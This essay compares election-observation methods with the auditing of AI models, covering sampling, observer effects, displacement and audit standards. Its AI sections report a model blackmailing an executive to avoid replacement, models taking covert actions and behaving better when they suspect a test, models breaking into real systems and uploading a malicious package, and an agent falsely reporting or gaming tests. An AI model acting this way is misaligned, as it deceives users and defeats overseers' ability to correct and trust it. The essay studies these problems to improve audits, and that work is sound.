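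- The auditor runs some sessions through ordinary customer accounts and checks that they appear in the log. If 300 out of 300 turn up, the rule of three suggests that no more than about 1 per cent of sessions like these are missing.

The last test would not work for a developer's internal use of its models, because an auditor cannot pose as an employee. The auditor would instead need direct access to the systems that record the sessions. OpenAI currently selects the records its embedded evaluators see, so any percentage they calculate applies only to those records.

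Privacy is a good reason to limit what auditors read. Williams and colleagues automatically removed names and other identifying details and published only aggregate figures. An outside auditor could leave the sessions on the developer's computers, run an agreed checking program on the whole sample and read only a small, anonymised part of it to test the program's accuracy. Leaving out everyone who objects to data sharing is simpler, but those people may well discuss more sensitive matters than other users do.

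Auditors without any access can still use public collections of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues tried their method on one such collection, WildChat, and found the method's predictions weaker but still informative. An outsider could use the same conversations to compare models from several developers, though people who let researchers publish their chats are unlikely to be typical users.

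### Repeat users and risky sessions

AI sessions come in groups, just as voters do. One company might run an agent on almost the same task thousands of times. If an auditor picks 100 customers and examines 30 sessions from each, those 3,000 sessions contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones. Drawing sessions one by one from the complete log avoids this problem.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of sessions per customer, and ρ measures how alike one customer's sessions are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). If m is 30 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, and the 3,000 sessions give about as much information as 310 independent ones. As a rough guide, finding no violations would then put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the violation rate, instead of 0.1 per cent.

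The auditor also has to decide what counts as a session. A request for a recipe and an agent working overnight on a company's servers could each count as one, though the agent has far more chances to do harm. Stratifying the sample by risk partly solves this problem. If 100,000 of the 10 million sessions involve agents with access to important systems, a simple random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 were clean, up to 9,500 of the high-risk sessions could still contain violations.

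If the auditor instead took 1,500 sessions from the high-risk group and 1,500 from the rest, a clean result would put the upper limit on high-risk violations at about 200. The limit for everything else would be weaker, at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, but for most safety audits the tighter limit on high-risk violations matters more. The auditor must weight the groups by their true size before publishing an overall rate, as analysts do for remote polling stations.

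### Searching for rare, severe behaviour

Stratifying doesn't help much with disasters that happen once in several million sessions or have not happened yet. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that a released model receives more requests, and more varied ones, than any test includes, so behaviour too rare to show up in testing can appear after release. It compares methods that steer a model towards a chosen behaviour while keeping the conversations plausible. Its examples are mild, such as swearing or switching language, but an auditor could use the same methods to look for sabotage.

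A targeted search can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour, but it cannot show how common that behaviour is. Random sessions cannot rule out the capability, however many of them are clean. If an auditor provokes 40 violations with 100 carefully designed attacks, the 40 per cent rate describes those attacks and not sessions in general, so the auditor should report it separately from any random sample.

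A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, even if the model didn't recognise it as a test. Kaur imagines an attack that would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. A single failure of this attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. But if the attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time against both models, the auditor would learn nothing from its failure about which one they have. Auditors could measure the difference by trying their search on a model with a deliberately planted flaw and on a similar model without it, and publish both success rates with their findings.

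## Does behaviour change when observers are present?

A perfect sample of polling stations can mislead if officials behave better while observers are watching. This effect is hard to measure because observers rarely choose polling stations at random, and the ones they pick might have had unusual results even without observers. Researchers have therefore sent observers to randomly chosen places and compared the official results there with results elsewhere.

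### Fraud at the polling station

The political scientist Susan Hyde found an early opportunity to test whether observers change behaviour in Armenia's presidential election of February 2003. ODIHR had 233 observers there, and its staff gave each team a list of polling stations. The staff picked these arbitrarily from the full list, without any information about how people there were likely to vote. They didn't use random numbers, but Hyde argues that the assignment was close to random.

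Across 1,764 polling stations, President Robert Kocharian averaged 54.2 per cent of the vote where observers didn't visit and 48.3 per cent where they did. Hyde holds Kocharian's side responsible for most of the election-day fraud.

Observers went to 70 per cent of polling stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only about a quarter in the region of Shirak. If voters in Yerevan liked Kocharian less, that would explain part of the 5.9-point gap. Hyde adjusted for urban stations and for stations near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region Kocharian came from, and the gap shrank only to 5.5 points. She also found that first-round results did not predict where observers went in the second round. These checks are reassuring, though her urban category combines Yerevan with much smaller towns.

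*Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises the separate concern that the gap might be an indirect effect of the mission's presence and have nothing to do with fraud. For example, some voters may have felt safer voting for the opposition with foreigners in the room.

Kocharian's official total was 49.48 per cent, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff, and Hyde suggests that observers may have kept him from reaching it. In the runoff two weeks later, he again did worse, by about 4 points, at stations that observers had visited in the first round. Officials there may have expected another visit.

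Hyde worked with The Carter Center's mission to Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff and was able to assign observers at random to villages and city neighbourhoods within the areas where its teams were going. Few people expected ballot stuffing, and President Megawati Sukarnoputri was far behind in the polls.

Megawati received about 6.5 per cent more votes in the villages on the observers' lists, or 91 extra votes in an average village, while her opponent's vote did not change significantly. The analysis covered 1,822 villages, of which 414 were on the lists.

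The teams reached only about 23 per cent of the villages on their lists. Hyde still compared all the listed villages with all the others, because villages that were easy to find might also have voted differently. Assuming that the visits caused the whole difference, she estimated that they raised Megawati's vote by 32 per cent in the villages observers reached. The margin of error runs from about 7 to 57 per cent, and even 32 per cent seems a large effect for a short visit.

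Hyde's best explanation is that some polling stations were closing early. Observers often said they might come back for the close, so officials probably stayed open until the legal closing time, which gave Megawati's less enthusiastic supporters time to turn up. This is speculative, but if it is right, observers can change a vote count even when nobody is cheating. Megawati still lost, with 39 per cent of the vote.

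The largest effect comes from Moscow, where Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and three colleagues ran an experiment during Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. They worked with the Russian group Citizen Observer, which sent volunteers to 156 of 3,164 polling stations, chosen at random. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the organisers kept the locations secret from both officials and observers until the last possible moment.

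The ruling party, United Russia, officially won 46.6 per cent of the vote in Moscow. Its share was 10.8 points lower where observers were present, which suggests that its real support was about 36 per cent and that it gained at least 635,000 votes by fraud. The researchers call this a lower bound because it assumes that observers prevented all fraud at their stations. Observers clearly didn't, since they reported violations serious enough to compromise the count at 43 stations, and officials removed them from many stations before the end.

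*Election observer effects* describes another experiment at the same election, with 768 observers in 21 Russian cities. The observers had small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote. Both results could be right if Moscow had more of the crude ballot stuffing that a volunteer can prevent by being in the room. Enikolopov's team did not claim that its estimate applied outside Moscow.

### Did observers prevent fraud or move it?

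Lower fraud at watched polling stations than at unwatched ones does not prove that observers reduced fraud overall. Suppose two stations would each have had 100 false votes without observers. A party learns that an observer is at one of them and moves 50 of its false votes to the other. The stations now have 50 and 150 false votes, a gap of 100, but the total is still 200.

Moving fraudulent votes to unobserved stations could explain very little of the gap in Moscow. Observers were at only 5 per cent of stations, so even if officials had moved every fraudulent vote that observers prevented, United Russia's share at the other stations would have risen by only about half a point. In Armenia, where observers visited about 42 per cent of stations in the first round, moving every prevented vote could account for 2.5 points of the 5.9-point gap. Kocharian's national total would then have been the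 same without observers, so they could not have caused the runoff. But moving votes at short notice would have been difficult because the mission did not announce its routes.

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln, 2012) describes an experiment designed to separate deterrence from displacement during voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election. The electoral commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Parties drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses, and could easily go to another centre if they found an observer at the first.

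The researchers grouped constituencies that had similar results in the previous election. From each group, they randomly chose one constituency to have observers and two to have none, giving 13 with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they randomly selected about a quarter of the electoral areas, the local subdivisions of a constituency, for unannounced visits by the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO).

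Displacement probably had little effect on the 26 constituencies without observers, so they serve as a baseline. Within the other 13, some unvisited areas were by chance close to a visited one and others were not, so the researchers could see whether registrations rose near observers. The number of registered voters grew by about 26 per cent on average between 2004 and 2008. The table shows how much lower that growth was in each kind of area than in constituencies without observers.

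| Electoral area | Another observed area within 5 km? | Growth compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | No | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed | Yes, one | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved | No | 4.1 points lower |
| Unobserved | Yes, one | 1.4 points lower |

Observers seem to have discouraged false registration across the whole constituency, perhaps because parties heard that observers were in the area. But an unobserved area close to an observer lost about two-thirds of that benefit, as one would expect if party agents were taking people there to register instead. The evidence for this displacement is stronger than the evidence for the constituency-wide effect of 4.1 points, which is the least certain of these findings. If observers had no constituency-wide effect, chance would still produce a result at least that large about 9 per cent of the time.

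Ichino and Schündeln also considered whether observers had merely made officials stricter. In a later survey of officials, about 60 per cent of those who reported an observer's visit said registrants had to show identification, compared with 56 per cent of those who reported none. That difference is too small to explain the results, though many of the officials surveyed had not worked on the registration itself.

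A simpler analysis that ignored neighbouring areas found a difference of only 1.6 points between observed and unobserved areas, which could easily have been due to chance. Without the second level of random selection, the researchers might have concluded that observers had no effect. They estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, after allowing for displacement. Similar coverage of the whole country would have prevented about 87,000, more than the final margin in the presidential runoff. That projection is shaky because the 13 constituencies were not typical of Ghana, and some of the people registered might never have voted.

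For Ghana's 2012 election, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 of CODEO's 4,000 observers, according to EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*. They sampled 30 per cent of polling stations in each of 60 constituencies and placed observers at 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the sampled stations, depending on the constituency. Every constituency had some observers, so the useful comparison is between unobserved stations in different constituencies. If observers push fraud to other stations, unobserved stations should have more fraud in constituencies with more observers.

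*Electoral fraud or violence* (Asunka et al., 2019) found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. In areas dominated by one party, activists used their local networks to move fraud to stations without an observer. In competitive areas they moved violence instead, which takes less organisation. A mission that measured only fraud would have missed the displacement in competitive areas.

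Manipulation can also move to a different time of day. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* examines a Russian vote that lasted three days. Observers watched and filmed during the day, but at night the law allowed only police guards, who stayed outside the sealed rooms. In 7 of the 9 precincts studied, photographs and videos showed signs of tampering with the ballot bags. Nine precincts are weak evidence about the rest of the country, but they show how a mission could watch all three days of voting and miss fraud committed at night.

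### Can good monitoring damage courts and media?

The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argue that competent observers can push governments towards forms of manipulation that do more lasting harm. Instead of stuffing ballot boxes, which corrupts one election, a government may take control of the courts, the media or the civil service, and so weaken institutions that people need every day.

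The Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012) illustrates the argument with Armenia. After the OSCE condemned the 2003 election, President Kocharian and his allies encouraged biased media coverage and pressured government employees to campaign for them. Pro-government forces won the 2007 parliamentary election, and observers judged it acceptable.

Simpser and Donno studied 944 elections worldwide between 1990 and 2007 and found that high-quality monitoring was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. The pattern fits their argument, but missions were not assigned to countries at random. High-quality missions may be more likely to go where a government is already tightening control, so the decline might have happened without them. A fall in media freedom also doesn't show that a government was replacing ballot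 stuffing with another tactic. The Armenian example suggests such a switch, but it covers only one country.

Their results look very different from those of the field experiments. *Improving electoral integrity with information and communications technology* suggests that some of the disagreement may arise because missions often visit places that are not randomly chosen and don't usually measure their own effect on irregularities. The studies also differ in scope, since Hyde compared polling stations on a single day, while Simpser and Donno compared countries over a longer period. Observers could reduce ballot stuffing on election day and still lead a government to pressure journalists before the next election.

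There is good evidence that observers deter some fraud where they are present, fairly good evidence that parties move some of it nearby, and suggestive evidence that governments respond by damaging other institutions. Simpser and Donno still support sending observers, because they think missions keep rulers from returning to ballot stuffing and are especially useful in countries that have not yet had sophisticated ones.

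### Do AI models know when someone is testing them?

Polling officials can usually see an observer, but an AI model has to infer from its instructions and surroundings whether it is in a test. The ability to do this is known as evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Both people and models were better at recognising tests in which an AI agent carried out a task than tests in ordinary chat.

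These models had been asked whether they were looking at a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the technical report released with the model, is a better guide to what models consider without being asked. In about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it might be in a test.

Models' ability to recognise a test matters mainly because they may behave differently when they think they are in one. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was in a test.

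That is a large difference, but it has the same weakness as comparing places that observers chose to visit with places they didn't. The researchers did not randomly assign the model's beliefs, so something else that happened in some runs may have made the model both more suspicious and less inclined to blackmail anyone.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needed. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers then altered the models' written reasoning to change whether it described the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning expressed awareness of a test and more common when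 it didn't. Some of the apparent improvement from training may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with recognising tests, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's output mentioning a test, although the suppression may have changed other aspects of the model's behaviour.

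Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. But the problem has not gone away, since Transluce found in 2026 that models adapt to who seems to be talking to them. Steinhardt told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning when they recognise a test. If so, a low rate of stated suspicion does not prove that models rarely suspect one.

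### When a model mistakes reality for a test

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

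Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. The models had been told something false, but this only partly excuses them because they had evidence against it.

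A measurement of evaluation awareness should therefore report both how often a model mistakes a test for real use and how often it mistakes real use for a test. A single score like Needham and colleagues' 0.83 combines the two errors. Even a model that is good at telling tests from real use could make the second error very often, because real sessions vastly outnumber tests. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions, of which 10,000 are tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and mistakes 2 per cent of the real sessions for tests, it will correctly identify 9,000 tests but misidentify roughly 200,000 real sessions. An auditor would want to know how the model behaves in those real sessions.

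### How could an AI audit measure the gap?

Evaluators can borrow random assignment directly. They could take a set of realistic tasks and randomly choose which runs contain clear signs of a test, keeping everything else the same. Any systematic difference in behaviour would then be an effect of those signs. Transluce uses much the same method when it varies the apparent user but keeps the task the same.

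The analysis should compare all the runs that had the signs with all those that didn't, whether or not the model's output mentioned them. Hyde did the equivalent when she kept villages on the observers' lists in the observed group even if no observer visited them. If evaluators sort runs by the beliefs stated in the model's output, they lose the benefit of random assignment.

The experiment would probably underestimate the difference between tests and real use, because a model may treat a session as a test even when the obvious signs are missing, just as fraud continued at some of the watched stations in Moscow. Evaluators therefore also need to compare tests with logged sessions from real use.

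If an auditor finds 20 violations in 10,000 test sessions and 50 in 10,000 randomly chosen real ones, the rates are 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. The gap is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.16 points. The audit should publish the gap and its margin of error alongside the test result, because a reader who saw only the test result would underestimate the violation rate in real sessions by more than half.

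The gap could arise even if the model did not recognise the test. Real users may ask for riskier things than the auditor did, or the model's tools may work differently in the test, as they did in OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT use. An auditor could narrow down the cause by replaying logged requests in the test environment. If the model misbehaves less there than it did in real use, the choice of requests cannot explain the difference, though the tools still could.

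The two-level design from Ghana would be more useful for auditing the company than the model. A model in one session normally has no way to pass misbehaviour on to another, but a developer's managers can move staff and attention between products. If they know that auditors will examine the chatbot, they may fix its problems first and leave the company's internal agents for later. An evaluator could randomly select some product teams for regular audits, randomly choose which of their systems to examine, and afterwards check a sample of systems from all teams, including those it had not audited. If problems became more common in the audited teams' unexamined systems, that would suggest displacement.

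A developer has far fewer products than Ghana has constituencies, so the result from one developer would be imprecise. An evaluator would need data from several developers to say much about the size of the effect. But even with one developer's data, the evaluator could find a product that the safety staff had neglected, and could report that without estimating an average.

The observer effect helps election observers but is a problem for AI evaluators. Observers in Moscow prevented false votes at 156 polling stations, which made the official result slightly more accurate and would have done so even if they had recorded nothing. If a model behaves well only during an audit, that behaviour protects nobody and makes the published findings wrong. Evaluators should therefore try to make their tests resemble ordinary use, while an election mission can put its observers in conspicuous uniforms,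 as CODEO does, so that people notice them.

Monitoring real sessions is closer to election observation, because a model that behaves better when it expects monitoring would then treat actual users better. But the developer would still need to know how the model acts when it believes that nobody is watching or that nothing is real. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude broke into other people's systems even though it was in a test that people had set up to study it.

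## By what standard are elections judged, and can verdicts be compared?

Observers who have seen how an election works still need a standard to judge it by. For decades, many of them asked whether it was "free and fair", the phrase the UN had used in Togoland in 1956. Journalists could quote the phrase and voters could understand it, but it reduced an event with dozens of parts to a single verdict.

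Hungary's 2026 election was hard to sum up in a single verdict because officials mostly ran the voting well, but the campaign was tilted towards the governing party. Calling the whole election "free and fair" or "not free and fair" would have misrepresented either the campaign or the voting.

The political scientists Jørgen Elklit and Palle Svensson objected in 1997 that the phrase "free and fair" implied a fixed, universal standard that did not exist. The 2005 Declaration of Principles conspicuously avoided it, according to ACE Project. *Improving OSCE election observation* (Eicher, 2026), an essay from 2009, explains that most elections meet some commitments and break others, so observers' reports tend to describe "shades of grey". Eicher is a former deputy director of ODIHR and has headed a dozen of its missions. *OSCE Election Observation* (Wake, 2026), by another former deputy director,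 notes that less rigorous observers and those with a political agenda still use simplistic labels. They have an advantage with journalists, because "free and fair" fits into a headline more easily than an analysis of campaign finance.

### From a treaty to a polling station

Leading missions now compare each part of an election with obligations that the country has already accepted. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding UN treaty, gives citizens the right to vote and stand in genuine, periodic elections by secret ballot. The Copenhagen Document, which the OSCE's member states agreed by consensus in 1990, is a political commitment, not a treaty, but it is more detailed. Eicher points out that it bans intimidation and requires equal media access for all candidates, which other texts often leave implicit.

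The Carter Center's *Election Obligations and Standards Database* uses international law because assessments based on it are more transparent, more objective and easier for host governments to accept. A government can dismiss a foreigner's opinion of its election more easily than a treaty it has signed.

The database, which dates from 2010, is a grid of 21 obligations against ten parts of an election, such as voter registration and vote counting. The Carter Center's *EOS Electoral Transparency Supplement* (2026) reports that it contains roughly 300 legal sources and more than 400 criteria for assessing an election. One criterion for election observation, for example, is that observers could enter polling places. The sources include treaties, court decisions, non-binding declarations and handbooks, so an analyst still has to check whether a source binds the country being assessed.

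Other organisations arrange similar material differently. The OAS starts with four attributes of a democratic election and breaks them down into questions, such as whether candidates face unreasonable hurdles. ODIHR has eight criteria, including "free" and "fair". The ACE Project concludes that these frameworks differ mainly in structure rather than in what they require.

Ballot secrecy in Hungary shows how an obligation leads to a recommendation:

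1. Under paragraph 7.4 of the Copenhagen Document, states must ensure a secret ballot or an "equivalent free voting procedure".
2. ODIHR turns this obligation into a criterion. Voters should mark their ballots alone in a booth, so that nobody can see a ballot before the voter casts it or trace it to the voter afterwards. Voters who need help, for example because of a disability, can ask for it.
3. The checklist asks whether voters are entering a booth together and whether anyone is voting outside it.
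4. The finding in 2026 was that several people had shared a booth in a statistically significant number of cases.
5. A recommendation should be concrete and based on a commitment or good practice. One that followed from this finding might ask the election authorities to train polling staff to stop people from sharing booths.
6. The next mission to the country checks what happened. ODIHR classes each recommendation as fully, mostly, partially or not implemented.

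A government that disagrees has to dispute a particular step. Hungarian officials could reply, for instance, that the extra people in the booths were helping disabled voters. The argument would then be about facts that observers could check, rather than about whether ODIHR likes the government.

These steps don't settle how much a violation matters. David Carroll and Avery Davis-Roberts of The Carter Center call this the most difficult challenge for observers, who avoid ranking the obligations because their importance depends on the country. In some societies, voters say they don't mind voting in public. The ACE Project suggests that observers there should record the lack of secrecy but need not treat it as harmful to voters' free choice. This advice seems risky, because a woman who says she doesn't mind her husband watching her vote may not feel free to say anything else.

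ODIHR's statistician analyses which problems at polling stations are associated with an overall rating of "bad" or "very bad". This shows how much weight observers gave to each problem, but not whether that weighting was right.

### Why doesn't ODIHR rank countries?

ODIHR applies the same commitments to every OSCE state but doesn't publish a ranking. According to ODIHR's *Methodology*, observation is meant to help states improve their elections, not to criticise some and praise others. In ODIHR's *Interview with Janez Lenarčič*, its former director likewise says there is "no such thing as a perfect election".

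A ranking could also mislead people, because ODIHR doesn't examine every election equally closely. Its election assessment missions usually consist of about a dozen analysts who visit for two weeks and draw no overall conclusion. ODIHR normally sends them where people trust the elections, but it can also send them where voters have no genuine choice and a larger mission would add little. A ranking based on the number of criticisms could easily put both kinds of country at the same level.

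ODIHR does compare countries with their own past. Its public database has recommendations going back to 2014, and since April 2018 its missions have systematically assessed whether governments carried them out. This is useful, although a government could improve its score by adopting many minor recommendations while ignoring one about control of the courts.

Mochtak and Lesschaeve's *Bias in the eye of beholder* compares 25 years of OSCE reports with experts' assessments. The two agreed closely, and increasingly so over time. Some of this agreement may be circular, since experts on elections probably read OSCE reports. Mochtak and Lesschaeve also found that the reports were lenient towards Russia and its allies, which counts against any claim by those governments that ODIHR is biased against them.

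Critics call ODIHR both too harsh and too soft. Eicher takes some comfort from this, but it doesn't show that ODIHR's verdicts are accurate, because each side could be right about different elections.

### What biases did Kelley find?

Critics of observers' impartiality had mostly relied on anecdotes until Kelley (2010), in *Election Observers and Their Biases*, examined case studies and a global dataset. ACE Project summarises five influences on verdicts from her 2012 book:

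- Intergovernmental organisations with less democratic members are the least likely to criticise other undemocratic states, perhaps because their members want to avoid similar criticism.
- Observers are much more likely to give a negative verdict because of obvious fraud around election day than because of administrative or pre-election problems.
- The policy priorities of donor governments can affect verdicts, particularly where aid is at stake.
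- Observers want democracy to succeed, so they may praise an improved election that still falls short, hoping to encourage further progress.
- Observers may worry that a harsh verdict will cause unrest.

Eicher says headquarters never told him what political tone to adopt, but parliamentary delegations that issued joint statements with ODIHR sometimes softened the findings. After one difficult negotiation, a delegation leader told him, "The problem, Peter, is that you wanted to tell the truth." Wake thinks cooperation with parliamentarians has been excellent in recent years.

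Strohal, who directed ODIHR until 2008, argues in *Democratic Elections and their Monitoring* that joint statements prevent "forum shopping", in which a government picks the verdict it likes best. The experience in Azerbaijan in 2013 suggests that a joint statement is worth having only if ODIHR can refuse to sign a bad one.

ACE Project replies to Kelley that a preference for punishing obvious fraud can be hard to distinguish from deliberate weighting. The reply is reasonable, since false ballots change the count directly, whereas nobody knows exactly how many votes a biased television station changes. But a mission could show that its weighting was deliberate by explaining it before the vote. If it explains only afterwards why press censorship mattered less than ballot stuffing, readers cannot tell whether it weighted them on principle or for convenience.

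Observers cannot use deliberate weighting to excuse the influence of members or donors, since who pays for a mission does not make a fault less serious. Praise for progress does little harm if the report states separately how much the election has improved and how far it still falls short. ACE Project says a mission may delay a statement that is likely to cause violence. Delaying the statement is better than softening it, because the public eventually gets the full verdict.

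AI evaluators have reasons to develop similar biases. An evaluator that has just obtained better access from a developer may want to encourage the developer with a lenient report. It is also easier to condemn a model that insults one user than one that slightly flatters millions, even if the flattery does more harm.

### What are AI audits measured against?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices.

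A developer's own policy is the easiest standard to start with, but a poor one for comparing developers. Suppose one developer promises that its model will deceive users in at most 0.1 per cent of sessions, and an auditor finds a rate of 0.2 per cent. Another promises at most 1 per cent, and the auditor finds 0.5 per cent. Only the second has kept its promise, although its model deceives users two and a half times as often. Audits that reported only whether developers kept their promises would encourage developers to promise less.

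OSCE states also wrote the standards by which observers judge them, but they wrote one text for everybody, and no state can weaken it alone. However, they rarely improve it either. In 2005, ODIHR listed possible new commitments that would make transparency, accountability and voter confidence explicit requirements. Governments had not acted on the proposals when Strohal wrote about them a few years later. An AI standard that took so long to amend would be out of date most of the time.

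A law applies the same standard to every company it covers, but that standard may test for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor could honestly confirm that an employer had complied and still tell job applicants very little.

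An outside standard would be the best basis for comparison if several evaluators used the same one. Until they do, an audit could report separately on the developer's promises, the law and the evaluator's own published criteria. Some proposals that the Center for Democracy and Technology describes would let outside organisations certify models against specific claims. A single certificate would be simpler than separate findings, but "certified" could mislead the public in the same way as "free and fair", by hiding what the auditor did not examine.

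### What do assurance levels make comparable?

Two audits can use the same standard and still deserve different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1, which represented the best existing practice in January 2026, would be the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 would be the near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

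METR's access to Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, but its November report was narrower than AAL-2 requires because it covered only how much AI was accelerating research.

The levels let readers compare how much confidence audits deserve, but not how safe the audited systems are. One developer could get a bad report at AAL-2 while its competitor gets a clean one at AAL-1. The competitor might be safer, or its auditors might have seen less. Developers will be tempted to advertise a high level as if it were a safety grade, so auditors should always publish the level next to the main finding.

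Audits must also cover the same kind of risk to be compared fairly. Brundage and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. If one developer's finding expired in March and another's dates from June, a table listing them side by side would be misleading. METR, which has worked with several leading developers, avoids comparing companies at all.

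### How could an auditor judge whether a model deceives users?

An auditor could assess deception using the same steps ODIHR uses for ballot secrecy. Suppose a developer has promised that its AI agent, which writes and tests code, will not deceive users about its work. The auditor can compare the agent's reports with a log of what it did. The details and figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Deceiving a user about a test |
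|---|---|
| Obligation | The developer's public promise that the agent will not deceive users about its work |
| Criterion | Whenever the agent reports a test, the log contains that test and the same result. |
| Checklist questions | Did the agent report a test? Is it in the log? Do the results match? If not, did the agent correct its report before the session ended? |
| Finding | In 3,000 random sessions with a reported test, 24 reports were false and uncorrected. The rate is 0.8 per cent, give or take 0.3 points. |
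| Recommendation | The developer should automatically compare every report with the log and show the user any mismatch. |
| Follow-up | The next audit classes the recommendation as fully, mostly, partially or not implemented. |

Deception is harder to establish than a breach of ballot secrecy. Two people who share a voting booth breach secrecy whatever their reasons, but a false report may be a mistake. The auditor could run an experiment in which the agent learns, in a random half of otherwise identical sessions, that the user cannot see the log. If false reports rose from 0.8 to 3 per cent in that half, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation. The result would still be uncertain if the agent might have recognised the experiment.

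The reason for a false report may not matter much to a programmer who relied on it and released untested code. The audit should therefore give the rate of false reports first and treat evidence of deception as a separate finding. It should also describe how serious the cases were, since a false report about a game is less worrying than one about hospital software.

### Will developers train their models to meet the criteria?

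Once auditors publish a criterion, developers can train their models to meet it. Sometimes the public should want this. An agent that learns to report only the tests it has run becomes more honest about its tests, just as a government that installs better voting booths makes voting more secret.

A developer could satisfy the criterion without meeting the obligation behind it. For example, the agent could run a trivial test that always passes, report it accurately and leave the user believing that the code works.

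Governments have done much the same. Eicher recalls a polling station in an opposition area where somebody had supplied pens with disappearing ink, so the votes had vanished by the count. Strohal describes a few governments as increasingly good at "keeping up the appearance of meeting OSCE commitments" while undermining the election.

ODIHR kept the 1990 commitments but revised how it checks them. It published its first handbook in 1996 and by 2010 had reached a sixth edition, which said more about electronic voting and media monitoring. AI auditors could similarly keep the obligation fixed and update the criteria. In the example, a revised criterion might require the test to be one that would have failed if the code were wrong.

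Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, rather than only check those a company has selected, and to protect audit criteria from gaming. But if the criteria were completely secret, developers would not know what auditors expected and readers could not check the verdict. ODIHR publishes its checklist questions but keeps its deployment plan secret before election day. Similarly, AI auditors could publish their obligations and criteria but keep the test prompts and the choice of sessions secret until the audit is over.

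Changing a criterion makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Auditors can solve this by applying both versions to one set of sessions. If 0.8 per cent of the sessions fail the old criterion and 2 per cent fail the new one, readers will know that the higher figure comes from the stricter criterion rather than a worse model.

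## What do observers publish, when, and who can withhold it?

ODIHR published findings on Hungary's 2026 election sixteen days before the vote, the day after it and seven months later. This timetable follows paragraph 7 of the Declaration of Principles. Under that paragraph, a mission announces its presence, reports during the campaign if it has something worth reporting, issues a preliminary statement after the vote and publishes a final report when the whole election process is over.

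The announcement gives the mission's mandate, its members and how long it will stay. This makes it harder for the mission to change its focus later, because readers will notice if it promised to examine the vote count and then barely mentions it. If the mission leaves early, people will also ask why.

Interim reports reach officials while they can still fix problems, and put facts on record before anyone knows who won. ODIHR reported in March how many cases Hungary's election commission had refused to admit, so nobody could accuse ODIHR of choosing that figure to suit the result.

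The preliminary statement usually comes within two days of the vote, although paragraph 7 calls only for timely statements and sets no deadline. Losing candidates are then deciding whether to accept the result, and their supporters may be deciding whether to protest, so a careful report two months later would come too late to help them. But officials may still be adding up the votes when the mission publishes its statement.

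By the time the mission publishes its final report, the courts have usually dealt with complaints and the mission has had time to check its data. The report contains the mission's recommendations and lets it correct anything it got wrong in the first days.

Missions give copies of their statements to the electoral authorities and may discuss the findings with them in private. This tells officials what to change and gives them a chance to point out factual errors. But officials cannot veto a statement, because paragraph 12 requires the host to let a mission publish without interference. If a government had a veto, readers could not tell which reports it had rewritten, so they would have less reason to trust even the ones it had left alone.

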